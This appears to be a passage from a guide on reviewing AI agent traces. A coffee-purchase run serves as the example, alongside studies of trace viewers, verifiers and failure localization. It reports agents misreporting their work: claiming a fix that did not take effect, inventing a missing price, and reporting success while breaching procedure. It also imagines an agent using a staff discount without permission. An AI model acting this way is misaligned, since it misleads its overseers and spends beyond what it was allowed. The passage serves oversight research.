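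A report can also describe the work accurately but be wrong about what it achieved. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. It had changed the limit, but the search page still requested 100 results. Similarly, the only false claim in the coffee agent's report is the one about the lowest price.

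### Reviewers with the full trace

The reviewer could read the record of the run instead of relying on the agent's summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a browser and leaves a trace of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

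In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could edit its plans and take over the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Twelve attempts produced an answer, and ten of those answers were wrong.

The most common error was a made-up price. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed this assumption.

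Another task was to put a pizza in a restaurant's online basket. One participant added two side dishes, read in the log that all three items were in the basket, and believed it, although the basket held only two.

These results measure the agent and the person together, so they don't isolate how well the participants reviewed. But the participants could see the trace and still missed errors that changed the answer. Many found the trace long and repetitive. Some looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd, so an answer of $45.00 for a $50.00 coffee set wouldn't prompt them to check.

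### Three shorter summaries

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries to make reviewing easier. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and another was a short written explanation with links from its phrases to screenshots. The third listed the requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions behind the answer. In a question about museum membership, for example, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests.

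The participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs by an agent using GPT-4o. With each summary, they saw two wrong results and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Explanation with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
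| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is plausible but uncertain. The percentages of wrong results caught correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst summaries differ by only six judgements. Each summary was also tested on a different set of tasks, and the errors in some tasks may have been easier to spot. Participants spent over two minutes longer on each result with the requirement list, which could explain part of its advantage.

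The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so a tick in the list meant only that the agent claimed to have met that requirement. The reviewer still had to open the screenshot to check the claim.

### Why a sensible list of actions can mislead

Participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Participants caught the smallest share of wrong results with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most.

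For example, a reviewer could briefly summarize the coffee run by writing that the agent looked at the offers, found the coffee set, applied a coupon and paid. The same summary would fit a run that used SAVE20 and paid $40.00. The agent's actions differ only in which code it typed, so a reviewer who approves the list of actions has learned almost nothing about the price.

A list of actions also has no row for something the agent didn't do. In the first study, participants asked the agent for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and half of the ten completed attempts were wrong. In most of those, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. The trace of the coffee run has no row for "looked for a better coupon", so the reviewer has to think of that action to notice that it's missing.

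Information that the agent looked for and didn't find is just as easy to overlook. Once the agent had used its estimate of the aquarium's youth price in a calculation, the estimate looked like any other price. Participants wanted a summary to show whether the evidence contradicted a requirement or the agent had found no evidence about it. They also wanted to know which other sources or options the agent could have tried.

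A list of requirements helps because it doesn't depend on what the agent did. A requirement such as "lowest price the shop offers" stays on the list even if no action in the run addresses it, and the reviewer can see that it has no evidence beside it.

Hiding the process altogether would still be a mistake. Participants became disoriented when the requirement list separated facts from the order in which the agent had found them. They went back to the full trace eight times with that list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some used the process to find real errors. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. When eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the full trace came first on average, although it was the least popular display overall.

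The process also matters when the result is right. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that between 27% and 78% of reported successes in a customer-service benchmark breached procedure. A shopping agent could get the coffee set for $40.00 by using a staff discount without permission. The price would look fine, and the reviewer would find the problem only by looking at how the agent got it.

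### More confidence, same errors

In the third study, the display showed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, so a missing fact no longer looked the same as a contradicted one. Twelve new participants judged runs by an agent using GPT-5, half with this display and half with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

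| Result | Ordinary trace | Trace with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right result, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The new display had higher accuracy only because participants using the ordinary trace rejected two correct results. The new display may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more. With so few participants, even the difference in speed could be due to chance.

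The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants felt less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt could signal a mistake. With the new display, they felt about equally sure in both cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, since some marked requirements the agent hadn't met.

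A team that adds such a list to its trace viewer should therefore not show a tick based only on the agent's claim. In the coffee run, a green tick beside "lowest price" would probably do more harm than having no list.

### Opening only the evidence

Much of a trace has no bearing on the result. Zhang and colleagues had two researchers label all 1,177 steps in 96 browser runs. A step counted as evidence if a person needed its content, or the state of its page, to trace or verify the answer. A price would count, and so would the filter the agent had used to find it. Failed attempts, blocked pages and ordinary navigation didn't count. Only 297 steps (25%) were evidence, or about three of the 12 steps in an average run.

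Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that contain such steps. On the 96 runs, it found 86% of the evidence pages the researchers had marked, and 80% of the pages it picked were ones they had marked.

HANSEL's rules can also exclude a useful clue, because they tell the model to drop blocked pages and abandoned plans. Suppose the coffee agent had tried to open a page about SAVE20, found a login form and gone back to SAVE10. HANSEL would probably leave out the SAVE20 page because it didn't contribute to the answer, even though the page would be the best sign that the answer was wrong.

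HANSEL then rebuilds each evidence page as a live page. It uses the agent's log to find the page's address and the actions the agent performed there, such as typing a search, choosing a filter or scrolling. It opens the address in a browser inside its own window, repeats the actions and highlights the evidence in red. In one example, an agent had to find a cheap student flat in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. The reviewer can correct the location on the rebuilt page, where the student filter and price sorting are already applied.

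HANSEL rebuilds pages by re-executing the agent's actions, which suits a search for a flat better than a purchase. To rebuild the coffee agent's confirmation page, it would have to repeat the payment, so stored snapshots and screenshots are safer for checking an order.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of them wrong. Participants used HANSEL for four answers and a simpler version, with the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited, for the other four. Both versions also listed the agent's steps, so the study doesn't test whether a trace is better than none.

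| Result | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, for tasks that ended with the correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Tasks that ended with the correct answer | 75% | 82% |
| The same, when the agent's answer was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time. Participants could finish half of their correct checks without leaving the window, whereas they often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser when they didn't have HANSEL. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants using HANSEL still failed to reach the right answer about a third of the time. Some only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions.

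HANSEL's count of evidence pages is one of its simplest features and may be among its most useful. When one agent was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, it noted that it was answering from its own knowledge. It had no page to support the answer, so the count was zero. A reviewer can notice a zero in a second, and it should be enough to prompt a proper check.

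### Checks that can't find the error

Neither study shows what the unsuccessful reviewers were doing wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely by giving 36 people six small programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

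They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required tests. In 23 cases the checking was general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its work. In 40 cases, participants tested something that could plausibly go wrong in that particular task. Of those checks, 35 produced evidence of the defect, but participants overlooked it five times.

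In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example couldn't reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund could, because the balance should be zero.

For the coffee order, checking that 10% off $50.00 leaves $45.00 is useless, because the arithmetic is correct whether or not the shop had a better coupon. Searching the shop for a bigger discount could expose the error. Similarly, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study often checked the arithmetic and missed an error elsewhere.

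People may be able to learn better habits. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so it's weak evidence.

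Experienced developers use shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at one company. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the output for anything odd. When the work involved a tool they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent, even though they were then least able to spot a mistake.

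The interviews took place in mid-2025 and can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That seems fair, but a test is a safer shortcut than a plan written beforehand, because only the test can reveal a mistake the agent made while working.

Reviewers may also be tempted to rely on the agent's reasoning instead of checking its result. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a model's answers to science and maths problems that they probably couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none.

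People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer. The published figures imply that they also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 53%, so the reasoning did not help them reject wrong answers. Another group, who saw arguments for and against the answer, accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a reviewer should ask for the case against a result as well as the case for it.

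### Letting another model judge

A company whose agents place thousands of orders a day can't have a person review each one, so it may use another language model to judge the runs. The same things that mislead people can mislead models. Advani tested how well five models separated false claims of success from real ones in the customer-service runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges gave higher marks to runs that ended in confident language, whatever the outcome. In a different set of runs with no closing messages, longer sequences of actions swayed the judges, and the best score was 0.54.

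The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, so a newer judge might do better. The way a judge works also matters. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one that follows stricter rules:

- It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it receives the run, because a model that has already seen the run tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did.
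- For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run.
- If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
- It makes a separate search for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket.

This verifier passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, two earlier judges. It would have a good chance of finding the mistake in the coffee run, because the screenshot with the SAVE20 banner is directly relevant to the price.

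*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that gives no verdict when its findings are inconclusive or its repeated checks disagree. On a set of phone tasks, it decided 82% of the cases and was right in 95% of those. A more ordinary judge that looked at images and always gave a verdict was right in 78% of all cases. A company could then have a person review only the undecided runs.

### Checking the $45.00 order

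These findings support a review in which the reviewer first writes down the requirements, then checks the final state without relying on the agent's report, opens the steps that contain the evidence, and finally reads the agent's assumptions. None of the studies tested all four stages together, but each stage addresses a mistake that participants or model judges made.

The requirements come first because the agent's account can influence what seems important. From the customer's request alone, a reviewer could write the first two columns of this table:

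| Requirement | Where to check it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One coffee set, of the kind the customer wanted | The shop's order page | Met |
| The lowest price the shop offered | The shop's offers at the time of the order | Not yet known |
| Delivery to the customer | The order page and the customer's real address | Met |
| No other purchases or subscriptions | The order page, the shop account and the card statement | Met |

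The last row covers side effects, which the customer wouldn't think to rule out. The list shouldn't include anything the customer didn't ask for, such as next-day delivery. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add these "phantom" criteria and then mark the agent down for missing them. If the request is unclear, the reviewer should ask the customer, for example, whether "lowest price" includes delivery. People's standards can also change when they see a result. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had returned five recipes out of six and decided that was good enough.

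Next, the reviewer signs in to the shop and opens the order page, which shows one coffee set, a payment of $45.00 and the right address. The card statement has one charge. These facts come from the shop and the bank, so they don't depend on the agent's last message. They fill in three of the four findings.

The reviewer can't tell from the order page whether the price was right, because it shows what the customer paid but not what else was available. The reviewer could look at the shop's Offers page now. If the banner is still there, the mistake is obvious. If the offer has ended, the page will no longer show it, and the reviewer needs the page as it was during the run.

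That leads to the evidence steps. Four of the 14 steps bear on the price:

| Step | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| 3 | Which coupons were on the Offers page |
| 4 | Whether the agent chose the right coffee set, at $50.00 |
| 9 | Whether SAVE10 brought the total down to $45.00 |
| 13 | Whether the order summary had the same total |

The reviewer should open the stored page at each of these steps, not just read the agent's description of it. The screenshot at step 3 shows the SAVE20 banner, so the customer could have paid $40.00. The other three steps are fine, and a reviewer who opened only those would have approved the order.

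When an agent's result is wrong, the run often contains evidence against it that a reviewer could find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of the failed runs in its sample, something that appeared before the failure contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

To check that SAVE20 worked, the reviewer could put a coffee set in a basket, enter the code and stop before paying. A total of $40.00 would confirm it. A rejection wouldn't prove that the code was invalid when the agent placed the order, because the offer may have expired by now.

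The assumptions come last, so that the reviewer has looked at the pages before reading a persuasive account of them. In the coffee run, the agent relied on at least three:

- The Offers page listed every coupon that applied to coffee sets.
- The text outline contained everything on that page.
- The customer didn't want to join a loyalty scheme for a further discount.

The second assumption was false because the outline was missing the banner's text. The agent probably wouldn't have listed that assumption if asked, because nothing in the outline suggested that text was missing. The reviewer, or another model, should therefore add to the agent's list by asking why $45.00 might not be the lowest price. There might be a coupon in an image, a discount on another page or a cheaper seller of the same set within the shop, and the reviewer can open a page to check each possibility.

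The reviewer can now give a verdict, and it helps to separate the agent's conduct from the result. Rosset and colleagues do this with two scores. The outcome is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}$$

Suppose the reviewer assigns three points to the right coffee set, four to the price, two to delivery and one to avoiding extra purchases. The agent earns full points except on price, where it gets two out of four for looking at the offers and using a valid code. Its process score is 8 out of 10, or 0.8, but the outcome is a failure because the customer asked for the lowest price and paid $5.00 too much. A dashboard that showed only the 0.8 would make the order look like a success with a minor flaw.

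For a $50 coffee set, a customer might reasonably check only the order page and the Offers page from the trace. Going through all four stages would be worth the time for a $5,000 order, or for an agent that will place the same order every week.

Sometimes the reviewer won't have enough evidence to judge the whole result. If the trace had no screenshots and the banner had since disappeared, the reviewer could confirm the item, the address and the payment, but not the claim about the price. The verdict should then be that the order arrived as requested, but that nobody can tell whether $45.00 was the lowest price.

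## Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Suppose the customer complains that a friend paid $40.00 for the same coffee set that afternoon, with the code SAVE20. The reviewer knows that the $45.00 order was wrong, but not which step caused the error. The run has no failed check to start from, and the mistake came ten steps before the payment.

### Four places to start

The wrong value is the most obvious starting point. The reviewer finds the step where the agent paid $45.00 and works backwards, asking at each step whether something new went wrong there or whether the step only passed on an earlier mistake:

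| Step | What happened | New mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The agent paid $45.00 | No, the basket already had this total |
| 9 | It went to the checkout with a total of $45.00 | No, this is the correct total with SAVE10 |
| 8 | It clicked Apply, and the total fell from $50.00 | No, the shop took off 10% as it should |
| 7 | It typed SAVE10 | No, it had already chosen this code |
| 3 | It read the Offers page and settled on SAVE10 | Yes |

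In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), annotators followed much the same procedure on 204 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent had to make a line chart in a spreadsheet, but the finished chart had points and no lines. At step 21, the agent had reasoned that "Points and Lines" was already selected, while the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. It then continued through the chart wizard without changing the chart type.

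The reviewer can also search for the value the agent should have used. A search for "SAVE20" in the stored observations and the model's outputs finds nothing, which suggests the model never had the code. Searching the DOM snapshots finds nothing either, because the code is part of an image. Text recognition on the screenshots finds it once, at step 3. If the code had turned up in an observation, the reviewer would instead have to investigate why the model ignored a better coupon.

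A reviewer can also list the steps that changed something outside the browser. In the coffee run these are steps 5, 8 and 13, where the agent put the set in the basket, applied the discount and charged the card. The list is the best place to start if the customer complains about a second order or an unwanted subscription. Here it leads only to step 8. Step 3 is not on the list because the agent was just reading a page, which changes nothing.

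Finally, the reviewer can compare the page with the agent's observation. At step 3, this comparison shows that the accessibility snapshot lacks the banner's text. Of the four methods, only this one explains the mistake, but it is slow because someone has to look at two versions of every page. It makes sense to use the other methods first and compare only the steps they point to.

The explanation affects who has to fix the problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues sort errors into 30 types. One of these, "observation omission", covers agents that fail to notice necessary information on the screen, and accounts for 11 of their 204 runs. That label would be wrong for step 3, where the model never received the code. The distinction hardly arose in their study, where the agents worked from screenshots, but a team whose agents read text outlines needs a separate label for information that the harness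 left out.

### Comparing runs that took different paths

If another run of the same task ended at $40.00, the reviewer can look for the point where the two runs diverged. Pairing rows by position worked for the coupon test because both runs followed the same script. But suppose the successful agent began by looking at the shop's Delivery page and going back. Its third step would be leaving that page, while the failed agent's third step was on the Offers page, and the later rows wouldn't match up either. A viewer that paired rows by position would report the first difference at step 2, where the successful agent's detour had nothing to do with coupons.

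The reviewer can instead pair steps that took place on the same page for the same purpose. Both runs stay in order, and a step without a partner gets a gap:

| Failed run | Successful run | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the shop | 1. Opens the shop | None |
| – | 2–3. Opens the Delivery page and goes back | Harmless |
| 2. Clicks "Offers" | 4. Clicks "Offers" | None |
| – | 5. Takes a screenshot of the Offers page | **The model now has SAVE20** |
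| 3. Clicks "Coffee sets" | 6. Clicks "Coffee sets" | None in the action |
| 4–6. Chooses the set and opens the basket | 7–9. Chooses the set and opens the basket | None |
| 7. Types SAVE10 | 10. Types SAVE20 | A result of the screenshot |
| 8–14. Applies the code, pays $45.00 and reports success | 11–17. Applies the code, pays $40.00 and reports success | A result of the code |

A program can find such a pairing by looking for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that occur in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let $L(i,j)$ be the largest number of pairs among the first $i$ steps of the failed run and the first $j$ steps of the successful one. It is zero if $i$ or $j$ is zero, and otherwise

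$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if steps } i \text{ and } j \text{ match} \\ \max\big(L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

For runs of 14 and 17 steps, the program makes 238 comparisons and finds 14 pairs. The three steps left over are the screenshot and the two steps for the Delivery page.

The program still has to decide which leftover steps matter. *Which Successes Make Good References?* (2026) gives a formal condition for a harmless detour. Let $s$ be the state that both runs were in, and let $B^-$ and $B^+$ be the unpaired actions that follow in the failed and the successful run. The detour is harmless if

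$$F_{B^-}(s) = F_{B^+}(s)$$

where $F_B(s)$ is the state after carrying out the actions $B$. In other words, both runs must be back in the same state before their next paired action. The visit to the Delivery page passes this test, since it ends on the front page with an empty basket, just where the failed run was.

If "state" means only the state of the shop, the screenshot passes the test too, because taking a picture changes nothing on a website. The test would then rule out the one difference that explains the price, so the state has to include what the model has read. Under this stricter test, the Delivery page fails too, because the successful agent knows the delivery charge and the other agent doesn't. Someone still has to judge whether that knowledge could have affected the choice of coupon.

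Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use this fuller kind of state, which covers both the agent's place on the site and the product details revealed so far. They built ten websites that log these states and ran six agents on 1,800 tasks. The "bifurcation point" is the last state that a failed and a successful run share before they diverge. In the coffee example, it is the Offers page. When neither agent was about to finish at that point, the failing agent's most common first wrong move was to open the wrong item's page.

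In other cases, the failing agent ended the task too early, while the successful one kept looking. Most of the steps it skipped were opening item pages and moving to other parts of the site. The two strongest agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, rarely skipped a search, but they too sometimes finished before examining the results.

A real online shop doesn't log its state for the reviewer. Even if it did, the log would record what the page revealed, which can be more than an outline gave the model, so the reviewer would still need the harness's log to see what the model received. *UI-Voyager* (2026) works without a site's log by matching steps whose screens are the same, while keeping them in order. On a live site, a rotating advert could make two views of the same page look different unless the comparison allows for it.

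Choosing how finely to match steps is also difficult. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) aligned failed and successful runs by coding agents, using the type, target and effect of each action. Comparing which files the agents opened was too coarse, since agents can explore different files and still reach a valid solution, or open the right file and miss the relevant function. Comparing functions worked better, and the first difference in functions typically came about 20 steps before the failed run ended. Shu and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't prove why the run failed. Matching browser steps by page address would also be too coarse, because the basket page has the same address whichever code the agent enters.

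### Viewers that connect or group steps

The reviewer often has no successful run to compare with, only one long list of actions. Several recent viewers try to add structure to that list. Their developers have tested them mainly on coding agents, so the results may not carry over to browser runs.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026) presents a viewer that shows an agent's run as a graph of linked steps. The viewer splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, and a person gives each link one of 12 labels. When a software test fails, the link to the agent's next thought is "informative" if the thought uses the failure to plan a fix, or a "misinterpretation" if it draws the wrong conclusion. The reviewer can then filter the graph, for example to show only repetitions or contradictions.

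The labels take a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier project where researchers labelled 14,000 pairs from 120 runs, and the initial labelling alone took months. The links also connect only parts of the same step or of neighbouring steps. In the coffee run, the important connection runs from the outline of the Offers page at step 3 to the code the agent typed at step 7, and TraceView has no link for it. The links around step 3 would probably all get favourable labels, since the agent read about a coupon and planned to use it.

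Five researchers tried TraceView on a run by a program-repair agent and filled in a survey. They found it more efficient than raw logs, with a median score of 5 out of 5. The median score for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing was 4, but at least one participant gave a 1. The survey didn't measure whether anyone found an error faster.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, August 2026) colours each action according to whether the agent was locating a bug, patching it, validating the patch or doing something else. The same command can belong to different phases. For example, running the tests before an edit counts as locating the bug, and running them afterwards counts as validation. The tool shows each run as a graph and merges repeated actions into one node. Across 3,973 coding runs, the average log had 35,664 lines and the average graph had about 35 nodes.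 Most of that reduction comes from putting the text inside the nodes, since merging removed only about 15% of the nodes.

Jyu and colleagues compared the tool with a command-line viewer in a study with five people, who got 21 of 25 answers right with the graphs and 2 of 25 with the command line. But the tasks suited the graphs. For example, participants had to find a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times or received more than 20,000 characters of output. Everyone also used the command line first, so they had practised the tasks by the time they saw the graphs. The study shows that a graph makes loops easy to spot, but the coffee run has no loops.

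*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, July 2026) reports a better-balanced study. Its viewer, also called AgentGUI, shows a run as a feed of distinct events, with a chart of how the agent spent its time and separate views for files and terminal commands. Eight participants each answered questions about two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent in the study. Half started with each viewer. In the runs, the agent was either training an image classifier or improving a prompt for medical questions.

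| Result | Hermes Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |

Participants were faster with AgentGUI than with the dashboard on all five types of question, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how long things took (59 seconds). The dashboard was a weak comparison for the timing questions because it had no time chart, so participants had to work from message timestamps. One participant scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

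Most of the questions asked participants to look something up and told them where to look, but a reviewer of the coffee run doesn't know what to look up. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Its participants answered ten questions about coding runs, covering what the agent did, where the error was and what caused it. They got 95% right with a new trace view and 76% with the ordinary terminal log. But the questions were multiple choice, which made the task easier by offering a short list of possible answers.

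### When grouping hides the step

Fourteen rows fit on one screen, so grouping does little for the coffee run, but it helps more with longer ones. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that research questions online, averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Reading them in full was so slow that the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 propose suspicious regions, which the annotators then checked. In a flat list that long, dozens of harmless rows may also separate the cause of an error from the row where the wrong value appears.

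Grouping steps shortens the list but can hide a mistake. If a viewer folded steps 2 to 6 into a phase called "Find the product", the heading would be accurate and every action in the group would have succeeded, so the reviewer would have little reason to open it. Grouping by page works better here because step 3 is the only step on the Offers page and gets its own row. In a different run, grouping by page could hide a wrong filter in the middle of 20 steps on one results page.

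Merging repeated actions has a similar drawback. Suppose the agent had opened the Offers page twice, once before the shop put up the SAVE20 banner and once after. A merged node would make the two visits look alike. Graphectory Viewer keeps a tab for each occurrence, so the evidence is still available, but the reviewer has to think to open both tabs.

A viewer could reduce these risks by marking any folded group that contains a failed action, a change outside the browser, or a screenshot showing text missing from the observation. It would have marked step 3 under the last condition.

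### How often people and models find the step

The best recent evidence on long runs is *LongRCA Bench* (2026). Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, 177 of them by browser agents, and had people mark the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. The runs averaged 156 steps, and the error typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered a two-night stay. A later check corrected a mistake in the food budget but left the hotel price unchanged.

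Their own method has a language model summarise the run in segments and pick out candidate steps. The model then rereads the original text of those steps, along with any earlier instructions behind them, to decide whether each error was new or inherited. This table compares its results with those of other studies:

| Runs | Exact step found | Method and model |
|---|---|---|
| *LongRCA Bench*, all 1,140 runs | 24.1% | The method above, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
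| *LongRCA Bench*, 177 browser runs | 33.3% | The same |
| *LongRCA Bench*, a sample of 200 runs | 31.5% | The same method, with Kimi K3 |
| *CUADebug*, 144 desktop runs | 29.2% | A model that inspects chosen steps and their screenshots |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.0% on the sample of 200, so the best results are about 30%. Newer models may do better. Counting answers within five steps of the error as correct raises the result for all 1,140 runs from 24.1% to 37.4%, so most errors are still missed.

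Good scores on short runs don't seem to carry over to long ones. *FALAT* (2026) reports scores of 46.0% and 29.1% on the two kinds of run in Who&When, an older collection whose runs average 22 steps. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried the FALAT method on their full collection, it found 2.8% of the faulty steps. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which may explain part of the drop, but with Kimi K3 the method still found only 18.0% of those in the smaller sample.

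People often disagree about the faulty step too. When two annotators independently marked the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Other studies report much higher agreement, but under easier conditions. The annotators for *CUADebug* agreed on 85.8% of runs, but they could see a model's proposed answer while they worked. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports substantial agreement on coding runs after leaving out the 24 of 110 runs where all three annotators chose different steps.

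Some of the disagreement comes from how the step is defined. *CUADebug* asks for the earliest new mistake, which is step 3 in the coffee run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) asks for the first step where the failure becomes visible, and an annotator could reasonably choose step 9, where the basket first shows $45.00. A team should agree on a definition before comparing its reviewers or tools. Judging an agent's process may also be harder in general than judging the outcome. Rosset and colleagues found that their verifier agreed with people less often about the process.

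More seriously, the labelled step may not be the one that made the agent fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) by restarting a coding agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs and measuring how often it then succeeded. The success rate should drop at a step that was a real mistake. The researchers then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run.

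The success rate didn't drop at two-thirds of the steps the models named. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop, and a person who labelled 30 of the runs identified it in two of them. These figures probably somewhat understate the labels' accuracy, because the measurements are noisy. In simulations, the full procedure itself found the right step only 28% of the time.

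The two GPT-6 models also each named a faulty step in eight out of ten successful runs, while the person did so in one. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the result is wrong before asking a model where the run went wrong.

In 81% of the runs, the agent was only reading something at the step with the largest drop, and in most runs that step came before or at its first edit. This supports checking what the agent had read before it acted, as at step 3, rather than reviewing only the actions that changed something.

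In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for even half of the loss. The same may have happened in the coffee run. Until it paid at step 13, the agent could have returned to the Offers page and taken a screenshot, but this may have become less likely with every step towards the checkout. It's also possible that this model almost never takes screenshots when it has a text outline. Its chance of finding SAVE20 would then have been close to zero before the first click, and the fault would lie in the harness's settings rather than in any of the 14 steps.

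## Replaying an agent's run to test a cause

The record of the coffee run suggests that the agent missed SAVE20 because its text outline left out the banner's wording. To test this, the reviewer can add the wording at step 3 and let the agent continue. Even if the agent then uses SAVE20, the added wording may not be the reason, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input.

### Why the same page can lead to a different choice

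A language model writes one token at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. In the standard formula, a token with score $z_i$ has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the choice at step 3 came down to two tokens, one that starts a click, with a score of 5.0, and one that starts a screenshot, with a score of 2.8. At a temperature of 1, the click has a probability of 90% and the screenshot 10%. At 0.5, the click's probability rises to 99%. At 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. A screenshot would have shown the model the banner, so a single random draw could have changed the price of the coffee set.

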